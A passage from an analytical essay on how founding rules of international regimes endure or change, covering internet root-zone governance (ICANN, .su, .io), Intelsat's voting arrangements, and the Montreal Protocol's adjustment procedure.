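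The undefined boundary between airspace and outer space is an even weaker example of a term whose meaning changes. States have not agreed on a height in sixty years of practice, and they already accepted in 1967 that a satellite in orbit is in outer space. The boundary has remained undefined because most space activity does not require one.

Vague wording seems to help a text last when nobody yet has to choose between competing readings and no court can choose for them. The wording is more likely to survive than the rule it originally expressed. The parties that act first have the most influence on the new meaning, much as the first countries to file for satellite positions gained priority. On the Moon, the most useful ice deposits are probably in a limited number of dark craters near the poles. If two companies from different countries want the same crater, Article II does not settle who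 may dig, and whoever has already declared a safety zone there will have the advantage.

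## Internet naming: country codes and control of the root

Internet naming rests on contracts and technical practice. No treaty obliges a state to accept that .fr belongs to France or that a particular company runs .com. But the founders of the naming system, like those of the treaty regimes, decided who has which rights, and governments have been trying to change some of those decisions since 2003. The system has no amendment clause, no ratification and no list of states with a veto, so if its founding choices are hard to change, the reason must lie outside treaty law.

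### From a name to an address

The domain name system, which the computer scientist Paul Mockapetris designed in 1983, turns names that people can remember, such as bakery.fr, into the numeric addresses that computers use.

1. The browser's computer passes the name to a *resolver*, a machine that looks up names. The user's internet provider usually runs it.
2. The resolver sends a query to a root server, which replies with the location of the servers for .fr.
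3. A .fr server replies with the location of the servers for bakery.fr.
4. One of those servers supplies the numeric address, and the resolver hands it to the browser.

Resolvers store the answers for a while, so they can usually skip the second step. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers, which all serve copies of one small file, the *root zone*. It lists about 1,400 top-level domains and the servers for each. Whoever edits this file decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them, but not what people publish under them.

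The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) handles edits to the root zone, most of which are routine. IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* (2026) records that in the last days of July it added security data for .paris and for Senegal's .sn, and removed one of the servers listed for El Salvador's .sv. An edit could also delete a domain such as .fr. Websites with .fr addresses would keep running, but within days most people could no longer reach them by name.

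Everyone gains from using the same root zone. Nobody would have a reason to switch to a second one that matched the first exactly. If it differed, the same name could lead to two different places, and an email could reach a stranger. If a shop bought a name in a rival root used by 2% of the public, the other 98% could not reach it at that name.

### The founding choices

In October 1984 Jon Postel and Joyce Reynolds, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, published a first list of top-level domains. The list had five general categories (.com, .edu, .gov, .mil and .org) and a two-letter code for each country. Engineers added .net in 1985 and later .int, for treaty organisations. The US Defense Department had paid for the early network, and most users were American, so .mil meant the American military from the start.

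Postel (1994) recorded in *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (RFC 1591) that .gov was originally for any kind of government office. A later decision restricted it to US federal agencies, though American state and local governments have since regained access. Other governments use their country codes, as Britain does with .gov.uk. The American monopoly is conspicuous but does them little harm, which may be why few have fought it.

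Postel based country domains on ISO 3166, a list of codes kept by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. He wrote that IANA was not "in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country", and ISO already had a procedure for that. ISO follows United Nations lists, so the codes reflect UN politics. Palestine received .ps in 2000, after ISO had given it a code. Taiwan has .tw, although ISO lists it as a province of China. Kosovo, which about a hundred states have recognised, has no ISO code and therefore no country domain.

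Taking country codes from the ISO 3166-1 list was the most adaptable of the founding choices, because an outside body keeps that list up to date. South Sudan became independent in July 2011 and had a code within weeks, without anyone amending a rule. The NPT would work in a similar way if its nuclear-weapon States were whichever countries the IAEA listed each year.

Postel handed many country codes to individuals who were willing and technically able, often without asking a government. Robert Elz of the University of Melbourne ran Australia's .au from 1986, and Vince Cate, an American-born programmer living in Anguilla, took on .ai in 1995. Under RFC 1591 such a manager was a trustee for both the country and the global internet community, and concerns about "rights" and "ownership" were "inappropriate". But IANA would normally transfer a domain only if the old and new managers both agreed,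 and would step in only if a manager had substantially misbehaved. Managers could therefore usually refuse to give up a domain, which gave them something close to ownership.

Klensin (2001) points out in *Reflections on the DNS, RFC 1591, and Categories of Domains* that Postel's rules predate the web and the commercial pressure that followed it. Country codes can now bring in large sums. Government projections cited by the law firm Hogan Lovells put Anguilla's income from .ai at about $49 million in 2025. Most governments that wanted control of their codes eventually got it. In 2001, for example, Australia's government had .au moved to a new national body without Elz's consent.

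Postel also thought it "extremely unlikely that any other TLDs will be created" beyond the generic top-level domains and the country codes, but others were created within a decade.

### How the United States came to hold the root

Until the late 1990s, Postel ran IANA under American research contracts, while the company Network Solutions registered names and edited the root zone under a separate American contract. In 1997 a committee that included representatives of the ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization proposed seven new generic domains and a governing arrangement based in Geneva. The American government opposed the plan.

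In January 1998 Postel asked eight of the root server operators to copy the root zone from his computer instead of Network Solutions', and they did. He reversed the change when American officials told him to. The eight had followed Postel without any legal order, so control of the root depended partly on whose version a dozen operators were willing to copy.

The Commerce Department then settled the matter with a policy paper in June 1998. By the autumn a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was ready to take over the work. Companies, engineers and user groups take part in its decisions, and governments advise it through a committee. The department expected to withdraw by September 2000, but it kept its contract with ICANN and approved every change to the root zone for another sixteen years.

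Two accounts explain why control went to a private body. Farrell and Newman, in *The Janus Face of the Liberal International Information Order*, stress American power. The United States worked out the new arrangements with its allies in forums from which it had excluded the ITU, and in close consultation with American business. Taylor (2017), in *ICANN See Clearly Now*, an undergraduate thesis, gives more weight to the engineers, who had good connections in Washington and believed the internet had to stay global and open. She argues that if several powerful governments had taken part from the beginning, the result could have been a patchwork of national systems, like the telephone network. The accounts are compatible. The engineers' design prevailed because the United States, the only government able to impose a different design, agreed with most of it.

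### The attempts to take it back, 2003 to 2025

At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003, China, Brazil and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee internet names. Delegates could not agree, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. In July 2005 the group proposed four options, ranging from a stronger advisory role for governments to a global council.

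In August the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after complaints from American religious groups. The United States had announced a few weeks earlier that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone. Other governments disliked .xxx too, but only the United States approved those changes. The European Union, until then broadly on the American side, proposed a new form of intergovernmental oversight in September.

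The second summit, in Tunis in November 2005, nevertheless left ICANN in place. Governments agreed that countries should not interfere in decisions about each other's country codes and that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that can discuss any internet governance issue but has no power to make decisions.

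The next attempt came in December 2012, when ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty covering international telephone and telegraph services. Russia and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, but withdrew the proposal. The final treaty did not mention domain names. Even so, 55 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign it did not, including the United States and most of Europe, partly because of an accompanying non-binding resolution on the internet.

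The treaty would probably not have transferred control of the root even if the proposal had passed, because it would have bound only the states that accepted it. The contract, the company that edited the root zone and most of the root server operators were in the United States. Farrell and Newman point out that in the ITU, governments that wanted tighter national control could have blocked changes they disliked, whereas under the private arrangements other states held the vetoes.

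The loss of trust after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance finally moved Washington to act. That October the heads of ICANN and the main technical bodies called for faster progress towards a global arrangement. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental organisation replaced it. ICANN's participants spent two years working on a plan. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it on 30 September 2016, and the contract lapsed that night.

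In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reviewed the twenty years since the Tunis summit. It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent but did not change control of the root zone.

### What moved in 2016 and what did not

| | Before October 2016 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving edits to the root zone | US Commerce Department, one by one | No government |
| Contract for IANA's work | Commerce Department with ICANN | ICANN with an affiliate it set up |
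| Last check on ICANN's board | The department could give the contract to someone else | Five groups within ICANN can jointly remove the board |
| Editing the root file | Verisign, an American company, under an agreement with the US government | Verisign, under a contract with ICANN |
| Place of incorporation | California | California, for the affiliate too |
| .gov and .mil | United States only | United States only |

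The changes in the first three rows are real. Before 2016 the American government could have refused to add a domain or tried to remove one, and it gave up that power. The committee of governments, in which the United States has one seat among many, is one of five groups that now act as a check on the board.

ICANN remains subject to American courts and sanctions law. Victims of terrorism with unpaid judgments against Iran tried to seize Iran's .ir domain from ICANN. A federal appeals court refused in August 2016, mainly because seizing it would have harmed other users, but an American court still decided what happened to Iran's domain. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the registry that runs .org to a private equity firm, and ICANN's board did so.

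The 2016 reform may even have tied ICANN more closely to California. The five groups' power to remove directors depends on the state's non-profit corporation law, so a move to Geneva would require rewriting the safeguards that replaced American oversight.

Taylor attributes the limited scale of the change to path dependence. At each turning point, participants already knew the existing structure and altered it by adding to the bylaws. This explanation is plausible for the two years of drafting, but it cannot explain the whole outcome, because the United States had ruled out the main alternative before the drafting began. An American withdrawal without conditions would have separated the two causes, but it never took place.

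The founding choice was nevertheless entrenched. It was meant to last two years, and it outlasted that plan even though many governments openly wanted to change it from 2003. The holder gave up control only when keeping it had become damaging, and chose the terms.

### .su, which outlived the Soviet Union

IANA added .su to the root zone in September 1990, fifteen months before the Soviet Union dissolved. ISO dropped SU from its main list in 1992, and the successor states got their own codes, such as .ru for Russia and .ua for Ukraine. In similar cases, the old domain was eventually removed. The removal dates below, except for .su, come from CircleID's *Thirty-Five Years Later, Moscow Comes Looking for the Soviet Union’s Domain* (2026).

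| Domain | Country | End of the country or its name | Domain removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .cs | Czechoslovakia | 1993 | 1995 | 2 years |
| .zr | Zaire | 1997 | 2001 | 4 years |
| .an | Netherlands Antilles | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| .yu | Yugoslavia | 2003 | 2010 | 7 years |
| .tp | East Timor, now .tl | 2002 | 2015 | 13 years |
| .su | Soviet Union | 1991 | Still in use | 35 years so far |

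These removals needed the cooperation of the local operator and usually of a government. The Soviet government no longer existed, and the Russian operator of .su had paying customers. *The Soviet Union might be safe after all* (Murphy, 2025), published on the domain industry news site Domain Incite, reports that ICANN declared its intention to retire .su as early as 2003 and that a consultation in 2006 drew many objections from .su users.

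In 2007 ICANN explained in *The lives of country code domains* that .su needed recognition by ISO, among other things, to stay. ISO keeps a side list of "exceptionally reserved" codes, which includes UK (Britain's main code is GB) and EU. Unable to change ICANN's rule, one of the Russian organisations behind .su persuaded ISO in 2008 to add SU to this list, on which the rule depended. Murphy found no other private body that had obtained such a listing.

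ICANN adopted its first formal policy on retiring country codes in September 2022. Under IANA's *Retirement of a Country-code Top-level Domain (ccTLD)*, a domain loses eligibility when ISO removes the country from its list, and IANA deletes the domain five years after giving notice. The operator can request up to five more years but must show specific problems, and wanting to keep the domain is not enough. If this policy had applied in 1992, IANA would have deleted .su by 2002 at the latest.

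Whether the policy on retiring country-code domains now applies to .su is disputed. ICANN's chair said in March 2022 that the Soviet Union was no longer eligible for a domain. *Statement on .SU ccTLD status* (2025), by the Russian registry RosNIIROS, replies that a domain can be retired only if its code leaves the ISO standard, where SU is still "exceptionally reserved". In April 2025 the body within ICANN that represents country-code managers came close to agreeing, telling IANA that the policy was relevant only when ISO had removed a code from both the country names and the reserved list. ISO has not removed SU from the reserved list since 2008, so on this reading nothing has triggered the process.

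Reports differ on whether ICANN has given formal notice that it will retire .su. According to Murphy, another trade site reported that ICANN had privately told the registry in February 2025 that it planned to retire the domain by 2030. CircleID describes this as formal notice. But ICANN's chief executive said in March 2025 that ICANN had sent no formal notice and had no timeline for sending one, and the registry said the same.

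The .su domain was still working in September 2026, with over 100,000 names. Since 1 September, anyone who registers, renews, transfers or edits a name has had to prove their identity through the Russian state's online identification system. If ICANN deleted .su, the national name system that Russian internet providers must consult could keep it working inside Russia.

Politics also discourages retiring .su. Days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф (the Russian-language equivalent) and .su. ICANN refused, saying it had no power to impose sanctions. Moscow would now see retiring .su for procedural reasons as a sanction, and Kyiv sees leaving it in place as indulgence. Postel's use of the ISO country list to keep IANA out of such questions works well when a country's code changes promptly with its status, but badly when the list is ambiguous about a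 code's status.

### .io, whose territory may change hands

The British Indian Ocean Territory consists of the Chagos Islands, which Britain separated from Mauritius in 1965. Britain then removed the inhabitants to make room for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. The territory has no permanent population, but it has an ISO code, IO, and therefore a domain, .io. Technology companies like the domain because it resembles "input/output". Murphy (2026), in *io safe for now as Trump puts Chagos deal on ice*, reports that the British company that runs it, a subsidiary of Identity Digital, makes over $40 million a year from registrations.

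On 22 May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. *io questions in sharp focus as UK signs Chagos treaty* (Murphy, 2025) describes the treaty's contents, which do not address ownership of .io. The domain's future would depend on a chain of events.

If the transfer takes effect in 2027, ISO might remove IO from its list in 2028. IANA would then send a notice of removal, and the .io domain would disappear in 2033, or in 2038 with the longest extension. Thousands of companies would have to move their websites and email addresses.

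However, ISO does not have to remove the code. Hong Kong kept HK, and its .hk domain, when sovereignty passed from Britain to China in 1997, and the island of Réunion has its own code, RE, although it is part of France. Swaziland kept SZ when it was renamed Eswatini. The .io domain is at risk because its ISO entry is for a specifically British territory that would cease to exist. ICANN has said that a change of sovereignty would not necessarily affect the domain.

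The transfer has stalled. President Trump criticised the deal in January 2026, and the bill to ratify it ran out of time in May. Doughty (2026), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in June that the American government had to be content with the deal before Britain ratified it. In September Trump called it a "terrible deal" at his first meeting with the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, then said Britain could not go ahead without American support, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

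In early November Burnham and Mauritius's prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, promised a joint plan by the end of December (allAfrica, *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre*, 2026). Burnham later spoke of a "recast" of the agreement (Le Mauricien, *Andy Burnham parle de Recast de l’accord sur Diego*, 2026). IO stays on the ISO list and .io is safe until a transfer happens.

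The operators of .su found a way to keep their domain after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The .io domain could lose its basis while it is more valuable than ever, and its owners could also ask ISO to reserve the code. If ICANN accepted that for .io, it could hardly refuse .su, and the five-year limit would then bind only operators who lack the influence to get their codes onto the reserved list.

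### Why rival roots have not replaced the original

No law stops anyone from publishing a different root zone. Several groups have done so since the mid-1990s, and in 2001 the company New.net persuaded some internet providers to carry its extra domains. These alternatives proved weak when ICANN chose .biz as one of its first new domains in 2000, though a small alternative root already had a .biz with paying customers. ICANN launched its own version, nearly all resolvers followed ICANN, and the older .biz became useless to its owners.

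The political scientist Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) includes a chapter on the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). As with the techniques in Arthur's example, a naming system becomes more useful as more people use it, so dissatisfied states had no attractive alternative they could use to press for change. The states that complained most at the UN summits never moved their own users to a separate root, although they could have done so at any time.

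Small departures have had more effect. In 2006 China began running top-level domains in Chinese characters that worked mainly inside the country. ICANN admitted country-code domains in non-Latin scripts in 2010, after years of requests from several governments. China's system was probably one reason, and it was credible because it supplemented the common root instead of replacing it.

Russia has gone further. A 2019 law created a national name system that Russian internet providers must consult, and in February 2026 the regulator began using it to hide particular services from Russian users. The system is still not a rival root. Russian users need foreign names to work, so it is useful only if it copies most of the global root zone and changes selected answers.

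For a government that mainly wants control at home, such filtering is better than either reforming ICANN or leaving it. Farrell and Newman describe a wider pattern in which authoritarian states that could not change global arrangements used domestic controls to insulate themselves. Filtering also relieves pressure on the common root, much as national exemptions relieve pressure on satellite power limits. The danger would be larger if several states added conflicting names, or kept domains such as .su running after ICANN had deleted them, because the same name would then work in one country and fail in another.

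### The 2026 round: more names, same design

ICANN has added generic domains in rounds. The design makes this easy because a new domain is one more entry in the root zone, and existing registrants don't have to change domains. The 2012 round drew 1,930 applications, according to Domain Incite, and produced more than 1,200 new domains, such as .shop and .paris.

The next round of applications for new generic top-level domains opened in April 2026. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) listed 1,615 applications from 481 applicants on 7 October. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reported that 1,610 remained by 17 November, including 333 for brands and 22 for names in other scripts. Some 709 applications still compete with another for the same or a conflicting name, down from 885 before applicants could switch to a second choice.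 As a last resort, ICANN will auction a contested name and keep the proceeds. Domain Incite reports that, unlike in 2012, ICANN has not endorsed any way for rivals to settle privately for cash.

Governments can object to proposed names, and members of their advisory committee may issue early warnings about names they find sensitive. Anyone may comment until March 2027. But ICANN's board makes the final decision, and each successful applicant signs a contract with ICANN, a California corporation.

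The expansion also follows the existing distribution of money and expertise. A basic application costs $227,000, though ICANN offers some applicants a discount of up to 80%. Of the 1,610 applications, 864 came from North America, 504 from Europe, 16 from Africa, and 11 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Top-level domains are not scarce in the way good orbital positions are, but popular words are, because each word, such as "shop", can be a top-level domain only once.

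## Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol: founding rules that were revised

The United States gave up its control of the internet's root zone after eighteen years, on terms it chose. In satellite communication it started from a stronger position, with most of the votes and the management of the whole system, but within seven years it agreed to give up both. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, replaced its central target even sooner, in 1990.

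### Intelsat's terms in 1964

Intelsat began as a joint venture to build one satellite system for the world. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which governments signed in August 1964 and Britain published two years later, listed nineteen founding members. Each government either joined directly or appointed a telecoms operator to join for it. The American member was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company Congress had authorised in 1962.

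Each member's quota set its percentage share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. As manager, Comsat also designed, bought and ran the satellites under the general policies of a committee in which it held most of the votes.

The committee decided ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast, which Comsat had by itself. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and charges, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. Under the original quotas, the threshold was 73.5 points. Comsat therefore needed support from other members on these decisions, for example from Britain and France. The other eighteen members had 39 points between them, so they could pass nothing without Comsat.

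The fifteen European members held 30.5 points if the smallest pooled their votes to gain seats. Voting together, they could block a major decision, because Comsat needed 12.5 points beyond its own and Canada, Australia and Japan held only 8.5. For contracts, launches and other urgent matters concerning the first satellites, however, the required margin fell to 8.5 after sixty days. Comsat could then win with the support of those three countries alone, so a united Europe could delay the first satellites by two months but not stop them. The match between the reduced margin and the three countries' combined vote seems deliberate.

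Countries that joined later could not end Comsat's majority either. Everyone's quota shrank in proportion as new members joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%. Comsat's share therefore could not fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%.

### A built-in renegotiation

These terms were explicitly temporary. Under Article IX, the committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report representing "all shades of opinion". The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members were to aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy.

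The deadline guaranteed a negotiation, but the 1964 terms would continue until new ones took effect, so a deadlock would have left Comsat in control. Still, the other members never had to persuade anyone to reopen the agreement, the step at which attempts to change satellite power limits or the NPT have stalled. Comsat also could not easily defend its majority as a settled right when its own government had signed the agreement as a temporary arrangement.

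### The conference of 1969 to 1971

The Americans wanted to change little. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, the 1967 US proposals kept the governing body about the same size, left Comsat as manager at least for the time being, and added an annual assembly of "low key importance". White House telecoms officials compared this assembly to a shareholders' meeting. They worried that if governments sent their own representatives, the assembly might become powerful enough to outvote the largest users, above all the United States.

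Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, said in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985) that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, had thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months. Intelsat had 69 members when they began and 79 when they ended, and most wanted to replace an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States" with an international one. Japan and Australia put together a package in 1970 that settled many of the disputes, and a smaller package settled the rest in May 1971. Governments began signing the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) that August, and it took effect in February 1973.

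| | 1964 terms | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's vote | 61%, and at least 50.6% after newcomers joined | Based on its share of use, with a cap of 40% |
| Major decisions | Comsat plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could Comsat block alone? | Yes | No, it needed three other governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years under contract, then a director general |
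| Body with one vote per country | None | Assembly of Parties |

No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on Intelsat's board, even if its share of use was larger. If Comsat's share was 52%, for example, and there were 24 other governors, Comsat cast 40% of the votes and the remaining 12 points were split equally among the others, half a point each. Comsat could still keep its opponents from reaching two thirds. But the board could also decide by the agreement of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares, so Comsat could lose even with two allies.

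Comsat lost less from the change than one might think from the numbers. The new agreement tied each member's share to its use of the satellites, and Washburn recalled that Comsat expected its share to fall anyway because other countries' traffic was growing faster. The director general also had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could expect years of further business. Even so, Washburn thought Comsat's chairman, James McCormick, took the outcome as something like a personal defeat.

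### What gave the other members leverage

A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and Comsat controlled only the American end. Foreign governments and their telephone companies decided whether to build stations and how much traffic to send through them instead of undersea cables. Comsat therefore had to keep its partners satisfied enough to stay.

American officials discussed the threat of a regional satellite system more than any other. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo written three months before the talks, called any such system outside Intelsat a danger to its "entire" structure. The countries that made the most long-distance calls were the most likely to want their own satellites, and if they left, the rest would have to share the cost of the global system. France imagined a loose confederation of three regional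 systems and was developing a satellite called Symphonie. The Soviet Union was planning a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

The United States had a strong answer because it was the only Western country that could launch a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. The memo recommended refusing to launch any satellite whose use would conflict with Intelsat's aims. It advised against even a launch for Canada without safeguards, since France would then ask for the same treatment.

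But the United States also hoped that European governments would help pay for the space programme that was to follow the Apollo Moon landings, and would drop plans for their own rocket. In October 1970 Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson offered them launches for regional satellites unless Intelsat found against the project. Comsat objected in December. Johnson (1971), in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, then told Comsat's president that the government would read the draft agreement more strictly. If 60 countries voted 35 to 25 in favour of a regional satellite, for example, neither side would have two thirds. On one reading Intelsat would have made no finding, so the American offer would stand, but on Johnson's reading the proposal would have failed.

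The final text, Article XIV, was a compromise. A member that planned a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would judge whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat and whether it would cause "significant economic harm". The Assembly's findings were only recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. Washburn said that the United States had come to the talks wanting only a single system.

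Nobody in Western Europe could have carried out the threat of regional systems in 1971. Symphonie flew in 1974 on an American rocket, on condition that its use remained experimental, and Europe's own Ariane rocket did not fly until December 1979. The threat worked mainly because such systems seemed possible in the future. Lipscy, whose book includes Intelsat among its cases, argues that members bargain better when they have alternatives, and here American officials made concessions years before the alternative existed. The interim clause probably mattered just as much, because it forced American officials to bargain while they still expected their share of the traffic to shrink.

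### From treaty organisation to company

Washburn said in 1985 that nobody had asked to amend the 1971 agreement, but the United States was already undermining it. In November 1984 President Ronald Reagan determined that the national interest required international satellite systems separate from Intelsat, and the FCC approved several the next year. American companies could now use the weak consultation rule that Europe had won. Other members could have found that these companies' systems would harm Intelsat, but they could not have blocked the systems.

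To protect Intelsat, the FCC barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network. Washburn, who had since served on the FCC, thought the ban was unenforceable. He also expected fibre-optic cables to take more business from Intelsat than rival satellites would. Gleason, an official at the US Commerce Department's telecoms agency, told Congress in 1997 that private systems and undersea cables had led Intelsat to study how it might restructure. A 1999 US Senate report argued that in a competitive market no company should keep the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental body.

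According to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown*, the US Congress mandated privatisation in 2000, and the process began in 2001. Intelsat could hardly ignore the law because its access to the American market depended on compliance. Members exchanged their shares of the system for shares in a private company, and a small treaty organisation remained to oversee service to poor and remote countries.

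### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. Researchers had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet established its cause. The treaty's main target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Because the evidence was still changing, negotiators included a way to change the limits.

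The Montreal Protocol also made further cuts the default. Under its original text, reproduced in EUR-Lex (1988), a 50% cut in CFCs would apply from 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

METI, Japan's economy ministry, publishes the adjustment procedure in Article 2. With the treaty's provisions on expert reviews and entry into force, it works like this:

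1. Expert panels review the science, the available substitutes and their costs at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to agree by consensus. If that fails, they may vote. An adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing-country parties and a majority of the others.
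4. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, notifies all the parties. The new limit normally binds them six months later, including any that voted against it.

If 110 developing countries and 40 developed ones vote, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Any 51 countries can block it, as can any 20 developed ones, but no country can do so alone. The parties have always reached consensus, so they have not yet needed a vote, but a country that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

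An adjustment to the Protocol binds every party without a new ratification because each state accepted the adjustment procedure when it ratified. A party that cannot accept an adjustment has to withdraw from the whole treaty, with a year's notice, whereas the maritime safety treaty lets governments object to technical changes.

The voting rule itself has changed. At first, the two-thirds majority had to include parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption. The United States, the European Community and Japan together used well over half of the CFCs, so they could have blocked any decision. The 1990 amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this test with the two separate majorities. This gave developing countries a collective veto over new limits and ended the large consumers' veto.

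### CFC-12, from a 50% cut to zero

CFC-12 was the usual coolant in household refrigerators and car air conditioners. The Protocol limits it together with four other CFCs. Each country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by a figure for how much ozone that chemical destroys, adds up the results and compares the total with its 1986 total. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

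The 1987 text froze developed countries' consumption from July 1989, cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998, and required no further cuts. In London in June 1990, the parties adjusted this to a full phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the deadline up to 1996.

| Year | Allowed under the 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
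| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the 1986 level. The parties made an exception after 1996 for essential uses, mainly asthma inhalers. Developing countries followed a later schedule. They froze their consumption in July 1999 at its average for 1995 to 1997, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and ended it in 2010.

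The procedure saved time, but the parties' willingness to act had other causes. By 1990 scientists had traced the ozone hole to CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, had announced that it would stop making them. Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and several expected to sell the substitutes. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, was harder to give up. In 1997 the parties used the same procedure to end its use in developed countries by 2005, but American strawberry growers and others then obtained exemptions for about another decade.

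UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds after 1992, some of them very small. In 1995, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the rule on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder substitute for CFCs. The figure was the percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption that a developed country could add to its HCFC allowance. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 5,000 of HCFCs, the limit fell from 8,100 to 7,800 tonnes.

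### New substances need ratification

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can change the limits only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. They adopted both kinds of change in London on the same day. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment required twenty ratifications and took effect seventeen months later.

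| Amendment | Main addition | In force |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | More CFCs, two solvents and a fund for developing countries | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs and methyl bromide | June 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | November 1999 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane, a solvent | February 2002 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | January 2019 |

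HFCs had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do almost no harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them, but India, China and others replied that the climate treaties should deal with them, and agreement took seven years. More than 160 parties have since ratified the Kigali Amendment, and from 2033 its members must stop trading in HFCs with countries that have not. A country that never ratifies it has no HFC limit of its own, but a developed country that opposed the 1992 adjustment would still have had to stop using CFCs in 1996.

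### The category that stayed

Article 5 of the Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each limit, provided they used less than 0.3 kg of the original chemicals per person a year. Without this concession, few of them would have joined. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in London that developed countries would pay into a new fund to help with the cost of switching to substitutes.

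The consumption test applied only until 1999. Since then, membership of the group has depended on being a "developing country", a term the Protocol does not define. The parties drew up a list in 1989 and have changed it mainly when countries asked. Romania and Slovenia asked to leave it, and several former Soviet republics asked to join. The group now includes about three quarters of the 198 parties, among them Qatar, Singapore and South Korea, but not Tajikistan, which is far poorer.

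Adjustments can change these countries' obligations but not how the group is defined. In the *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997), the parties used the simplified procedure to revise part of Article 5 on production. In 2007 they brought forward the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs by ten years.

By 2016 the developing-country group was too varied for one HFC timetable. India wanted more time for its growing industry, and the Gulf states argued that substitutes did not yet work well enough in extreme heat. The negotiators kept the Protocol's two categories, developed and developing countries, and divided each in two.

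| Group under Kigali | Years used for the baseline | First limit | Final cut | Allowed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 | 15% |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 | 15% |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 | 70% |
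| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 | 90% |

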